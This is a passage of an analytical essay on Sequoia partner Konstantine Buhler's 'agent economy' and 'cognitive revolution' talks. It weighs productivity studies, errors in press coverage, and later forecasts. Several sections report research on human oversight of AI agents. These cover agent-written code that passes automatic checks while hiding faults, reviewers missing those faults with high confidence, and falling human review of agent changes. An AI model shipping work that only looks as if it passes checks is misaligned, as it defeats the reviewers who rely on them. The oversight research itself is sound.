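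The extra work fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review spread from about 19% to 84%. The problem would be worse for a one-person company, whose only worker would also be its only reviewer.

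The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It's weaker evidence that quality held up, because reversals don't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

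More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the types of AI tool combined, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their previous level and commits, or saved sets of changes, to 2.8 times, but releases of finished software rose to only 1.3 times.

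They attribute this to people remaining a bottleneck in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified illustration with the same elasticity and equal weights, suppose finished output is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over some of their part.

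The 30% gain in releases mostly doesn't test agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The leverage Buhler describes appears in both studies, but it is much larger for the step that AI performs than for the product a customer receives.

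### People are often confident in work they have not checked well

Supervision poses a problem for the essay's hope that workers will become more questioning. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. On two of the tasks, the agent produced code that passed the automatic checks but had a hidden fault. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

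Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who caught a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one, so careful checking used up a good part of the time the agent had saved.

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of faults people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing what agents can do may therefore be less useful to a manager than knowing the work itself. That is a problem for Buhler's forecast if people stop doing the tasks that taught them to judge the work.

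Seeing results may help people catch hidden faults. After participants learned how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that could be practice. They also caught half of the faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the common experience that people are careful just after something has gone wrong.

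Laboratory tasks can exaggerate carelessness, because nobody's job depends on them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on supervision consists of artificial checking exercises or theory. But the available data from real projects also show less review when people rely heavily on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers it calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, before agentic tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

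People have less to review when an agent's doubtful work is easy to pick out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A manager who compared only their accuracy would have missed most of the difference in how much review they needed.

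### Work that cannot tolerate chance errors

Some jobs seem entirely unsuited to a stochastic mindset. A hospital can't accept 85% accuracy in drug doses even if the agent handles more patients, and employees won't forgive a wrong salary even if the payroll department has become more productive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes can be serious or irreversible, that people can't reliably find them by reviewing outputs alone, and that no pre-release test can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take.

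The usual reply is that companies can contain the errors with tests, limits and human approval. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents with a person in the loop did better than fully autonomous ones. Many companies already limit how long agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

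In the worked example, tests and approvals reduce the number of errors, while limits reduce the cost of each error. If a bad order would cost 20, the unchecked agents are a terrible choice, but a spending limit that caps the loss at 3 makes them a good one again. The harm from a fatal dose can't be capped this way. Tests also find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, as the hidden faults in Dissanayake's experiment showed, and a person who approves hundreds of routine requests will probably stop reading them. Approval works best when a company requires it only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

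For payroll, it is often better to have an agent write a conventional program than to have it calculate each salary. The company can test the program against last year's payslips and then run the same program every month. The program may still contain a mistake, but it won't introduce new ones at random each time it runs.

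## How the talk was reported and what Buhler argued next

Sequoia Capital's recording of the keynote had about 451,000 views by June 2026, though fewer people probably heard Buhler's part because he spoke last. No major news organisation seems to have reported the keynote. The written response came mainly from newsletters, guides for founders and company blogs.

The press sometimes covers Sequoia partners' ideas. Fortune (2026) wrote about *Services: The New Software*, an essay by Julien Bek of the firm's London office, when it had close to 3 million views on X. Bek's subject is closer to Grady's part of the keynote than to Buhler's.

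### What readers took from it

ProductGeeks began with the size of the market and put "vibe revenue" in its subtitle, using Grady's term for sales that come from customers' enthusiasm and may not last. In *Move Fast and Fix Things (104)*, published by the technology research institute Envisioning, its head Michell Zappa called the keynote "very VC-centric" but otherwise great, and Buhler, the last speaker, "by far the most interesting". Zappa's highlights included shared protocols, trust, and the prediction that people will spend more of their time managing agents. He also liked the idea of agents working inside other agents, which he compared to the internet as a network of networks.

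InnMind's guide for cryptocurrency founders connected the agent economy to Web3, the movement to build online services on blockchains. The connection is reasonable for tiny payments between machines, which often use stablecoins. But none of Buhler's three requirements needs a blockchain, and an agent can buy office chairs through the ordinary card network. The guide also links to InnMind's templates for token offerings, so InnMind had its own reason to stress the connection.

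Detailed criticism of the talk is hard to find. The best evidence against an easy transition to agent trade comes from research that doesn't discuss Buhler. In Microsoft's simulated market, for example, agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received.

### Errors in the accounts

Several writers seem to have worked from automatic transcripts without checking the names. InnMind calls the security company XBOW "Expo" and Pat Grady "Packer Radio", which is how the video's automatic transcript renders his introduction. Astana Hub's *The trillion-dollar opportunities of the AI industry* lists only Buhler and Huang as speakers and leaves out Grady. The next year, InnMind's *Sequoia AI Ascent 2026* (2026) named Buhler as the interviewer of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026) shows that another partner, Stephanie Zhan, interviewed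 him.

*The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future*, an online profile from November 2025, is one of the longest accounts and the least reliable. It attributes Grady's market estimate to Buhler. It also gives the length of Buhler's part as 27 minutes, which is about the length of the whole keynote, although it later mentions that he presented with Grady and Huang. It dates MCP's announcement to November 2025, a year late, although Coconote's notes on the keynote had already mentioned MCP that June. It describes XBOW as "formerly referred to as Expo", probably because of a transcription error. Some of its quotations may be genuine, since its definition of the agent economy closely matches other accounts. Others have no traceable source, including a remark Buhler supposedly made to founders in 2021 about keeping "AI" out of pitch deck titles.

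That remark reappears in a later profile on the website Yespress, which also gives $10 trillion as the projected size of the "agent economy market". Buhler used that figure for the whole American service industry.

Bitdeer AI's *The Rise of AI Agents* credits Buhler with introducing the concept of the agent economy. The idea of software that trades goes back at least to the agoric systems of 1988, and the phrase was in use by 2002, when two IBM researchers, Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart, published *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*. They simulated pairs of competing sellers, each a program that learned by trial and error what to charge while its rival did the same. Programs that learned to take later consequences into account made more profit and had fewer price wars. Buhler's contribution was to bring the idea to AI founders, with a short list of what they would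 have to build.

### The $10 trillion presentation

Buhler's next big presentation was on a different subject, the "cognitive revolution", in which machines take over mental work as they once took over physical work. Sequoia Capital released the video, *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution* (2025), on 28 August. By June 2026 it had about 433,000 views, nearly as many as the keynote. The presentation was also the basis for a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

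Buhler argued that beyond a certain size, a complex system needs specialised parts as well as general ones. Specialisation took a long time during the Industrial Revolution. On the timeline that Sequoia Capital published with the video, the first steam engine dates from 1712, the first factory system from 1779 and the perfected assembly line from 1923. Its AI equivalents are the first GPU (a chip that performs many calculations at once) in 1999, the first "AI factory" in 2016 and a "cognitive assembly line" in "202X".

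These dates don't support such an early arrival. The first gap shrank to about a quarter of its length, from 67 years to 17. If the second gap shrank by the same proportion, its 144 years would become about 37, and the cognitive assembly line would arrive around 2053. For it to arrive by 2029, the second gap would have to shrink to an eleventh. In *Sequoia Capital*, the blogger Tonuno (2025) adds that the first factories ran on water power, so their arrival can't have depended on a better steam engine.

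The $10 trillion is what Americans spend on services. According to Tonuno, Sequoia estimated that AI had automated about $2 billion of it. (Tonuno also gives this as 0.2%, but $2 billion is 0.02% of $10 trillion.) To find the most promising occupations, the firm multiplied the number of people in each by their median salary. The totals were large for nurses, software developers and legal workers, and Sequoia had invested in companies serving each group.

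AI companies would collect only part of this money. If AI did a tenth of the work at a fifth of the current price, these companies would earn $200 billion a year. Sequoia responds that the total would grow, just as software spending grew from $350 billion to $650 billion with the spread of cloud products. The same could happen in services if lower prices bring in customers who now go without them.

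Tonuno also reports a less convincing argument about the stock market. Large service firms such as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis aren't in the S&P 500, and Sequoia expects AI to produce service companies that are. But most American states don't allow people who aren't lawyers to own a law firm, so while a company that sells legal AI can join the index, most law firms that use it can't, however productive they become.

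Buhler kept all three requirements from May as investment themes for the following 12 to 18 months, alongside voice and open-source AI. He now treated identity as half of "persistent memory"; the other half was an agent's ability to store and recall what it has learned. He also took a more ambitious view of security, imagining several AI guards for every person and every agent, which software might make affordable.

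The example for communication protocols was an AI that searches for a product, compares prices and places the order by itself. Such an AI could weaken online platforms that keep customers mainly because they are convenient. This example is the closest the presentation came to an agent economy in Tonuno's account, though only the buyer has an agent.

A salesperson using Rox could have one agent watching each client, and Buhler suggested that one person's leverage might rise 100 or even 1,000 times. Companies in Sequoia's portfolio expected the computing power used per knowledge worker to rise at least tenfold, and thousands of times in optimistic cases. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a cost, and an agent can use a lot of it checking on a quiet client every minute without selling anything.

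### From the October interview to AI Ascent 2026

In October 2025, Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg interviewed Buhler at a Citadel conference on financial markets. Bloomberg titled the episode *Sequoia Partner Konstantine Buhler Talks Agentic AI*, but its description lists a deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD, his conversation with Huang, and the future of AI. The interview is therefore weak evidence that trade between agents was still central to his thinking.

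By January 2026, Sequoia Capital had published an essay in which Buhler argued that Netflix's $82 billion acquisition made sense in the era of AI.

Buhler, Grady and Huang gave the keynote again at AI Ascent on 20 April 2026, and this time Huang covered agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), she declared 2026 the year of agents, while Buhler argued that AI would do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labour.

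According to *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled*, by the developer Hunter G, machines already do more than 99% of physical work, and the keynote predicted that they would soon do 99.9% of cognitive work. The keynote compared intelligence to aluminium, which was once precious enough to display at Tiffany's and became disposable after electrolysis made it cheap. The comparison fits price better than quality, because a buyer can test aluminium, but a small business that pays a few cents for a financial analysis may have no way to tell whether it is right.

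The 2026 keynote did give agents one economic role, as users of software. Hunter G reports its argument that software tools will become more valuable as more agents use them, contrary to the common view that AI will destroy software companies. The agents might also buy the software, but they wouldn't need to trade with one another.

### *The Cognitive Revolution*

Buhler set out the whole argument in September 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*. He writes that physical work went from 99% biological to 99.9% machine in about two centuries. People did 99% of cognitive work a century ago, he says, and he predicts that machines will do 99.9% of it "in the near future". He expects people to keep thinking as much as before while machines do vastly more.

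If people keep doing 1 unit of thinking, machines must do 999 units for their share to reach 99.9%. How bold this forecast is depends on how the work is measured. Buhler counts navigation, payroll and insurance pricing as cognitive work, and says computers already perform quadrillions of operations around the clock. Machines may have passed 99.9% long ago if the measure is operations, but they are nowhere near it if the measure is wages. Physical work has the same problem, since human muscle supplies almost none of the world's energy but plumbers and nurses still earn a living partly with their hands.

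Buhler's estimate of the market has grown too. He now starts from a world economy of about $120 trillion and suggests that roughly half of it could be physical work and half cognitive, which would put cognitive work at about $60 trillion. He gives no method for the split. He also says that most valuable tasks need both kinds of work, which means that a surgeon's fee, for example, could be counted in either half.

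Buhler argues that growth will come from people finding new uses for thinking as it gets cheaper. He cites the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Buhler writes that "intelligence per Watt" has been falling more than tenfold a year, though he must mean that its cost has. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost a tenth of a cent in five years. Radiologists could study a scan for longer, and small businesses could afford analysis they now do without.

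The essay has much more about people who lose out than the written accounts of the 2025 talk do. Buhler describes "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period when British wages lagged behind output. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose 46% and real wages only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output rose 90% and wages 123%. Buhler concludes that wages caught up with productivity and then overtook it. By his own figures, wages grew faster than output after 1840 but still had not caught up by 1900. Over the full 120 years, output per worker rose about 177% and wages about 150%.

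He thinks this transition could be harder in one respect, because workers may have only five years to adapt, compared with forty during the Industrial Revolution. He says the central policy question of the next two decades is how to help people change as fast as their jobs do.

The essay omits trade between agents, shared protocols and the stochastic mindset. Buhler keeps the idea of people as managers, with a junior analyst directing a hundred models. He also suggests that coding agents are only this revolution's spinning jenny, the machine that let one person spin many threads at once, and that the revolution's equivalent of the car may not exist yet. One of his candidates is a personal agent that would organise someone's life as a chief of staff organises a chief executive's. He doesn't mention this agent buying things, though it might well do so.

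His emphasis on trust has also changed. In 2025 he expected agents to keep track of each other's reliability. In the essay, he says that being accountable for a choice and being trusted by other people are among the things that will stay human the longest. A machine can draft a treaty, he writes, but "someone still has to sign it". This view is compatible with an agent that buys chairs within limits a manager has signed, but harder to reconcile with agents that have their own creditworthiness.
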